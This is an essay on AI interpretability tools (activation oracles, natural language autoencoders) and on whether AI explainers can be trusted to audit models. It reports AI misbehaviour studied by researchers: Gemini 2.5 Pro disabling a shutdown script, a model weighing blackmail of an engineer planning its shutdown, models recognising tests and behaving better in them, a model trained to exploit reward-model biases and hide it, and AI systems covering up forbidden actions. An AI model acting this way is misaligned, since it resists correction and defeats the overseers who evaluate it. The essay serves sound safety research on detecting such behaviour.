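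The researchers compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A model read a description of a group and tried to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81 to 83% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of written descriptions. In a second test, the model had to recognise example texts instead, and the two kinds of group were about equal, at 82%.

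In 97 of 100 graphs for questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, a state or country such as Texas in the question about Dallas. It overlooked the relevant features in two of the other graphs, and the third had none. Researchers already knew to expect this step, so they could check for it with little reading.

The results on arithmetic were much worse, although the scores were still high. Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 addition problems to see whether it would find the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Only 12 of the 1,885 automatic groups had names that described any part of an arithmetic mechanism. The rest had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, a model picked out the right feature 87% of the time. The groups passed this test because they were coherent, but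 a person who read only their names would have learned almost nothing about how the model adds.

Patel and colleagues also used AI models to choose which graphs people should read. GPT-5 mini grouped the features in graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, based on the group names and some of the feature descriptions. The researchers read the top ten and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B predicted "Fork" after the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Many features about rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and the model went on to name a fork of the Flathead River, so it seems to have been planning ahead.

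Reading all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, so the researchers would probably never have found this example without the filter. But no person read the other 990 graphs. GPT-5.4 rated them from labels like the ones that missed the addition mechanism, so it could easily have given a graph a low rating because the labels did not describe an important mechanism in it.

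## AI models that translate activations into prose

Some newer tools feed an activation directly into a language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences rather than through features and graphs. Anyone can read the result, but it is hard to tell which sentences are true.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, each from a copy of the model it was meant to read. They write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put a placeholder in front of it for each activation. At an early layer, they add the target model's activation to the oracle's own:

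h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here v is the target's activation, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and |h| and |v| are their sizes. If |h| is 10 and |v| is 50, the researchers shrink v to a fifth of its size before adding it to h. This scaling gives activations from any source a similar strength.

The oracles learned from about a million example questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation.

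The researchers then tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. From activations alone, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its wrong answers look just like its right ones because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

Even a correct answer from an activation oracle may reveal little about the target model. An activation contains much of the text that led to it, so the oracle could recover that text and then answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

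*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. An earlier kind of activation reader, built from Llama 3.1 8B, got 64% right, and the same model did equally well when it was given only the text and the question, without activations. In other tests, when the reader had learned facts that the target had not, it often answered with those facts. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word is not in the text.

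Questions can also lead an oracle towards an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on getting past electronic locks, its response was a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Researchers can also only ask about problems they have already thought of.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

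A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, with NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

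They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E / E₀

E is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. E₀ is that distance when the reconstructor always outputs the average activation. If E₀ is 0.5 and E is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect copy gives an FVE of 1, and always outputting the average gives 0.

A fresh copy of the target has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer. The team therefore began with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude was given the text but not the activation, so its lists were guesses. The team then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce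 the activation from the list. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and is trained to favour those from which the reconstructor makes better copies. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

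Nothing in this training checks whether a description is true. A false description can help the reconstructor if it leads to the right activation, just as a witness could help an artist draw a stranger's face by falsely claiming that the stranger was a certain film star.

The two models could also develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. With the warm start, the team found little evidence of a code, because the FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French.

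In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes in small artificial tests where he knew every fact in every text. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on certain false statements from the verbalizer. A second reconstructor, which had not been trained on that verbalizer's output, depended on them far less. Paraphrasing would probably not expose a code like this, because a good paraphrase would preserve the false statements.

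Training can also fail to reward a true description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show why. NLAs scale every activation to a length of 1. If a description fits several possible activations, and μ is their average, then the lowest error any reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2|μ|

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, so the lowest error is 2. The description "east or west", when correct, rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is also zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a description that is true and useful.

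### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used NLAs to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

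Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the NLA's descriptions of five such conversations for the names of languages. In each, the language the model was about to use came up long before the answer began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

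In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

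The researchers also tested a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was halfway through a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

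The most important use was to look for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. In one test, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although its written reasoning contained no such suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with Claude.

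Nobody can verify directly what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on tests than on real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those it has when a prompt says it is being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for every one, though some of the differences were too small to mean much.

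These checks support comparisons between tests more than they support the percentages. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if a single description showed awareness. If the grading went wrong for only one description in 1,000, this rule would still flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

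### Finding a hidden motive and predicting behaviour

A benchmark with a known answer shows more clearly how much NLAs help. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive that connected these habits.

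Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, then found a description that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained traces of the invented study. That advantage is fair, since a company could do the same with a real model. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, an NLA gave it no further help.

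Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. The NLA's text revealed the word for most of the models they tried. But this comparison requires a version of the model without the secret.

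NLAs did not help in a test on behaviour that nobody had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use and measured which changes to the prompt removed it. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short piece of code does. Renaming "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to one in 30.

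An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given change would make a difference. It did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

The tools sometimes improved the agent's predictions, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's text stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. A person reading the same text would also have to guess at the connection. Several of the NLA's developers worked on this study, which makes the negative result more convincing.

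### How often the descriptions are false

Much of what an NLA writes about the text is confabulation, meaning fluent, specific statements that are false. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's description correctly identified the subject as a person's real name, but the names it gave, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", were all wrong.

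In one test of the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, an AI judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text. In another, a judge that saw only the description had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
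| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

So a description can make mostly wrong claims and still contain enough information to identify what comes next. The first column may also slightly overstate the problem, because a claim about the model's plans can be true even if nothing in the text supports it. For example, Opus 4.6 was planning to write "rabbit" when the word was not yet in the poem.

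The type of claim makes a big difference. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in the July 2026 report *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, give these figures for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6:

| What the claim is about | Share that fits the text |
|---|---|
| A theme | 64% |
| A named person, place or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

In one case, the NLA correctly described a passage as being about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. Both rules are based on claims about the text, which people can check. Nobody knows whether the rules work equally well for claims about what the model is planning or has recognised.

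In the Anthropic team's work, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. The team had expected it might fall, because deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation and bad writing increased as the reconstruction improved.

To find the reason, Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, replaced them one at a time with false alternatives, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. He detected an effect for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases where he knew that the activation contained the information. The reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but failed when he hid their content words. The score seems to depend on the general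 subject of a description, so it creates little pressure to get the details right.

Lek and colleagues tried a different reward. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. In the earlier example, "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north and south when the noisy copy leaves several directions possible. For Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of claims with no support in the text from 78% to 61%, while the descriptions kept about the same amount of useful information.

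### Remarks about Carthage

Because the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, an NLA might just repeat what Claude would expect an activation to contain. Zhang and Turner tested this by corrupting the guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the warm-start text.

In the first experiment, they ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to all its descriptions, but stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of the main training. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

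They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. One guess compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This bias was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 training steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. Training can therefore remove at least some biases that Claude introduces, if they don't help the reconstruction.

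The third experiment went much worse for NLAs. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. An NLA that started from such statements had little trouble catching up with a normal one:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
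|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible, meaning they were not true of the text. Someone who saw only the two reconstruction scores would think the NLAs were about equally good. Training made the second NLA slightly more truthful and the first considerably less truthful.

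Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, a few true words may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude was meant to write only false statements, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, Claude may tend to invent similar things about similar texts, which would let the reconstructor learn what each kind of invention stands for.

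The experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. Zhang and Turner say the results may not carry over to larger models, and their NLAs were much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. They also relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims, but the judge is probably not the main problem, because Lek and colleagues used a DeepSeek model and found a similarly low rate of supported claims in Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Even so, a high FVE is poor evidence of truthful text, because the more truthful Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than Zhang and Turner's.

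### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Better training might reduce false details, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score measures the wrong thing. A description can score well if it contains enough information to identify the activation, even if it does not explain what the activation does in the model.

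A description of an activation might have two parts. The first lists words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. A safety team wants to know the second part, but if the first is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second adds nothing to the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words happened to alter the reconstruction.

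The editing experiments seem to answer this objection. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the poem, so the words must be related to what the activation does. In another experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits act on an activation that affects the output, but they point out that the evidence comes from the model's behaviour after the change, not from the reconstruction score. The result also doesn't establish whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

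They raise the same doubt about awareness of tests. An activation that represents only that a prompt looks artificial would also be more common in tests, and less common after someone makes the prompts realistic. The checks show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded part of this in May, when they wrote that their objective does not require truthful text. They treat descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where people need it least. Researchers can confirm a guess about faulty training data by finding the data, but if the guess is about a real model's secret goal, there may be nothing to check it against.

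The argument about the score is convincing, but it does not show that the explanatory parts are usually wrong. In the auditing benchmark, descriptions led an auditor to the right motive several times as often as other tools did, and that motive explained the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers test a sample of such explanations by changing the model's activations, and mark the rest as unconfirmed. That seems reasonable, though someone has to decide which explanations to test.

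### More text than anyone can read

NLAs translate unreadable lists of numbers into English, but they produce a separate description for every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the length of each description at about 500 tokens. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, describing just one layer of the model would produce 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read them, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

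Producing the text is also slow and expensive. The team considers it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a free service on Neuronpedia that outside researchers can use. By default, it allows 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. At that rate, translating 10,000 tokens takes more than five hours.

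The Anthropic researchers therefore read only a small part of the text themselves. For the language-switching cases, a computer searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In the auditing benchmark, an AI agent chose which tokens to translate and read the results. To measure confabulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out and judged the claims. For awareness of tests, an AI grader read the descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, fewer than the grader reads for four transcripts, and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

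Sampling can easily miss something brief. Suppose a model recognises a test in a passage of 20 tokens, in an answer of 4,000. The chance that 50 random tokens include at least one from that passage is

1 − (1 − 20/4,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The sample would miss the passage almost four times out of five. Something like this seems to have happened in the blackmail test, where the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected suspicion. Translating more tokens might not have been enough, because the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right next to where the model wrote it.

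Searching and grading also depend on knowing what to look for. A search for "Russian" is quick once someone has noticed that the model answers in Russian. The grader for test awareness was given instructions about tests. Even then, the researchers needed some effort to make it distinguish real references to a test from descriptions of exam-style questions. Those instructions would not have led it to report signs of a different problem in the same descriptions.

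## Does an AI summary bring back the need to trust a model?

When researchers audit a model with a natural language autoencoder, AI models do most of the reading and people mostly see the results. But researchers wanted to look inside models partly to get evidence that didn't depend on any model's statements, and an explainer model's summary is itself such a statement.

Olah raised this problem in 2023, when AI models had just begun to label neurons. He wrote that relying on AI to audit AI raises "significant concerns about whether we should trust the model we are using". He thought clever workarounds surely existed, but that many would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He also described a middle way, in which AI speeds up the research but "the important parts are still verified by humans".

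Written out in full, the worry is an argument with five premises:

1. Interpretability adds to the evidence from a model's behaviour because it does not depend on a model's honesty.
2. To show that a model is safe, people need more of interpretability's output than they can read.
3. They therefore rely on an explainer model's summary.
4. Their conclusion is then no better founded than their trust in the explainer.
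5. They trust the explainer because of how it behaves, and this is the kind of evidence they hoped interpretability would replace.

If all five premises are true, a summary of a model's internals is only as reliable as the behavioural evidence about the model that wrote the summary. The argument is much stronger for some safety claims than for others.

### Trust in a tool and trust in a model

People had to trust interpretability results long before AI models began reading them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Some places appeared to respond by chance because the analysis tested so many and did not correct for this.

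Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They recommend that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

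Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe two more cases in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, other researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. When they switched to a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared.

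Smith and his co-authors on Google DeepMind's interpretability team think that methods can mislead whether or not they look inside a model, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove ideas and combining evidence from several sources. They no longer believe, as the team once did, that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous.

In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they never had to examine its internals.

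The first premise is still partly right, because trusting a tool's accuracy is different from trusting a model's honesty. A sparse autoencoder makes mistakes, but it does the same calculation whether or not anyone is checking. Researchers can measure its mistakes on problems they understand, such as addition, and expect similar mistakes on similar inputs.

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Smith and his co-authors report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Weakening the signal could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Smith and his co-authors doubt it. An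 explainer is also a language model, so good test results are weaker evidence about an explainer than about an autoencoder.

### Whether people need to read so much

People can sometimes answer an important safety question without examining much of a model. The researchers found Sonnet 4.5's signal for being tested with only one pair of prompts. One told the model that it was in a test, and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, then subtracted the result from the model's activations during the alignment tests. A person can follow every step of this method, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

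Results like this one help explain why Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities during 2025, a shift it announced in December. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which in hindsight was a poor guide to whether the tools were useful. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody expected, but simpler methods usually did better once researchers knew what they were looking for.

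The team now judges methods by whether they help with a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Smith and his co-authors write that near-complete reverse-engineering is "not needed" to make advanced AI go well. They also see no sign that the reconstruction error of dictionaries is going away.

In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field had fixed on narrow ideas of how it could help, such as reverse-engineering a model completely to be sure it contains no deception. He suggested that interpretability could also help investigate what a model has done, for example if a company catches one putting a serious security flaw into code that monitors AI systems. The model might have been confused, and other people will not respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Investigators already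 know which action they need to explain, so they can ignore most of the model.

Anthropic's team gave similar reasons when it announced its own change of priorities in December 2026. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking". The team now focuses on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down. Some of the monitors Anthropic uses on its products already rely on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

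*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a forum discussion, objects to this shift because researchers who judge methods by their results on tasks will stop producing understanding. Natural language autoencoders are one of its examples. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, and the thinking described in the text, which is what people want to monitor, may be made up.

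The bigger problem for the narrow approach is that some safety questions are broad. People investigating a security flaw can start from the flaw, but auditors checking whether a model has any hidden goal may have nothing to start from. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about deception. But *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that they can't prove a model has no circuits for deception unless they know they haven't just missed them.

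Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a summary short enough for a person to understand could ever support such a claim. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the summary would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. It could keep the main patterns but would lose the rare cases, where risks often arise. People may not notice the loss, because looking for an explanation encourages them to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

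Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer researchers to study large patterns of activity, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. This would make models quicker to describe. But a description of large patterns also leaves out rare cases, so it would do little to rule out a hidden behaviour.

Narrow questions can also require a lot of reading. A monitor may have to check every conversation a model has for just one kind of behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that careful oversight of every action would cost too much for very powerful models, while careful oversight of only some actions could miss rare but serious failures. It proposes having cheaper AI models judge the rest. Smith and his co-authors add that AI agents already run some of their interpretability investigations.

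People can do some of this work without an explainer model, by searching for keywords, sorting features by fixed rules, or using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. They then have to trust the tool's accuracy but not its honesty. However, someone has to decide in advance what such a tool should look for, so people depend on explainer models most when they want to find problems that nobody has thought of.

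### Checking a claim without trusting its source

A claim can deserve more trust than its source. Suppose someone says that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Finding these two factors takes a while, but anyone can confirm them with a single multiplication, even if the person who suggested them often lies.

Many claims in interpretability can be checked without trusting the model that suggested them. NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian, and once the researchers had found those examples, the reliability of the descriptions no longer mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also backed up their other case studies with independent methods.

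Now suppose someone says that 8,641 is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it. The simplest way to check is to try dividing it by all 24 primes below its square root. Checking a report that an audit found nothing is similar, except that nobody has a complete list of what to try. People would have to repeat much of the audit to confirm the report.

Even a completely accurate summary can mislead people by leaving something out. If it lists three problems, people can confirm each one by changing the model's features or searching its training data, but these checks won't show whether the summary missed another problem. The fourth premise is therefore wrong about many claims that a model contains something, but close to right about claims that it does not.

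People may also be unable to check a claim that something is present. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that many safety methods assume evaluating work is substantially easier than doing it. For example, a company may train a model on people's ratings to reward true statements, but this fails if the raters can't tell which statements are true. People could similarly be unable to check a summary of features for which they have no concept.

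### Competence, honesty and shared failure

People who rely on an explainer model need it to be competent and honest, and to catch problems that their other checks miss.

Competence is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can test explainers on cases with known answers. The results so far are mixed. Labels that are much too broad can score well, and most of the specific details in NLA descriptions are false. But an explainer that often fails can still be useful, since people can check what it finds. The AI auditor that used an NLA to look for a hidden motive found it in 12 to 15% of attempts.

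When such an auditor finds nothing, people learn very little. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the auditor would miss a real one 85% of the time. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean report is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The report has lowered their estimate only from 10% to 8.6%.

Honesty is harder to establish, because a dishonest explainer could do well in tests and still give misleading summaries when it mattered.

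Even a competent, honest explainer may miss the same things as the model it describes. For example, if both learned from similar text, they may lack the same concept. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in AI judges. They had nine models grade other models' answers to thousands of difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy.

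For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. The judge probably accepted some wrong answers because it would have given them itself, so a judge can favour a related model without being trained to.

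### When two checks miss the same cases

Suppose a company tests a model's behaviour and also uses an explainer model to interpret its activations. Each check misses one dangerous case in 10. If the misses are independent, the two checks together miss only one in 100. But if both checks always miss the same cases, the second catches nothing the first missed, and together they still miss one in 10.

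The truth is likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause, so 5% of dangerous cases defeat both checks together. In the other 95% of cases, each check independently misses a share q. Each check misses 10% overall, so

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This makes q about 0.053. The share of cases that both checks miss is then

0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.053

or about one in 19. The second check has roughly halved the number of missed cases, when it might have cut the number tenfold.

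Adding more checks doesn't help much if they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how far the mistakes of real models coincide. They had pairs of open models judge the same factual claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and recorded how often both accepted a false one. The study covered 15 models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. For any two checks, the share of cases that both miss is

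m = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the share both would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra share both miss because their failures are correlated. If each check misses 10%, the formula becomes m = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

The table applies this to 1,000 dangerous cases. Two of its correlations come from the study by Gorbett and colleagues, and the others from the examples above.

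| How the misses are related | Correlation | Cases that both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Like two models' written answers | 0.25 | 33 |
| Like probes on two models' activations | 0.28 | 35 |
| Half have a common cause | 0.47 | 53 |
| All have a common cause | 1 | 100 |

The comparison between written answers and activations matters for the first premise. Smith and his co-authors list "decorrelated evidence" as an advantage of interpretability, meaning evidence that is wrong in different cases from other evidence. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' answers with probes on the models' activations, the share of false claims that both readers accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their mistakes coincided at least as much as those of the written answers.

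This does not refute Smith and his co-authors. The study compared two models' activations with each other, whereas a safety team would usually compare one model's activations with its own behaviour, and those might mislead in different cases. The study also concerned simple factual claims and used probes, which don't write summaries. Still, it shows that looking at activations does not automatically make two checks independent.

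Shared mistakes are hard to notice because they look like agreement. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted could be false. Some of these mistakes show up as contradictions. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they must both be wrong about one of the claims, which a reader can see without knowing any arithmetic. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent. Depending on the method and the data, contradictions revealed from 5% to 78% of the shared mistakes.

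Using a large panel of models may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much independent information as two.

Using AI readers may also make interpretability fail more like other safety methods, as Olah feared. Dung and Mai compared seven safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on feedback from AI models was vulnerable to six of the conditions. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty, was vulnerable to only two: a model that becomes deceptive early in training, and safety training that has dangerous effects in new situations. The analysis is tentative, but it led them to recommend interpretability as one layer of a larger defence.

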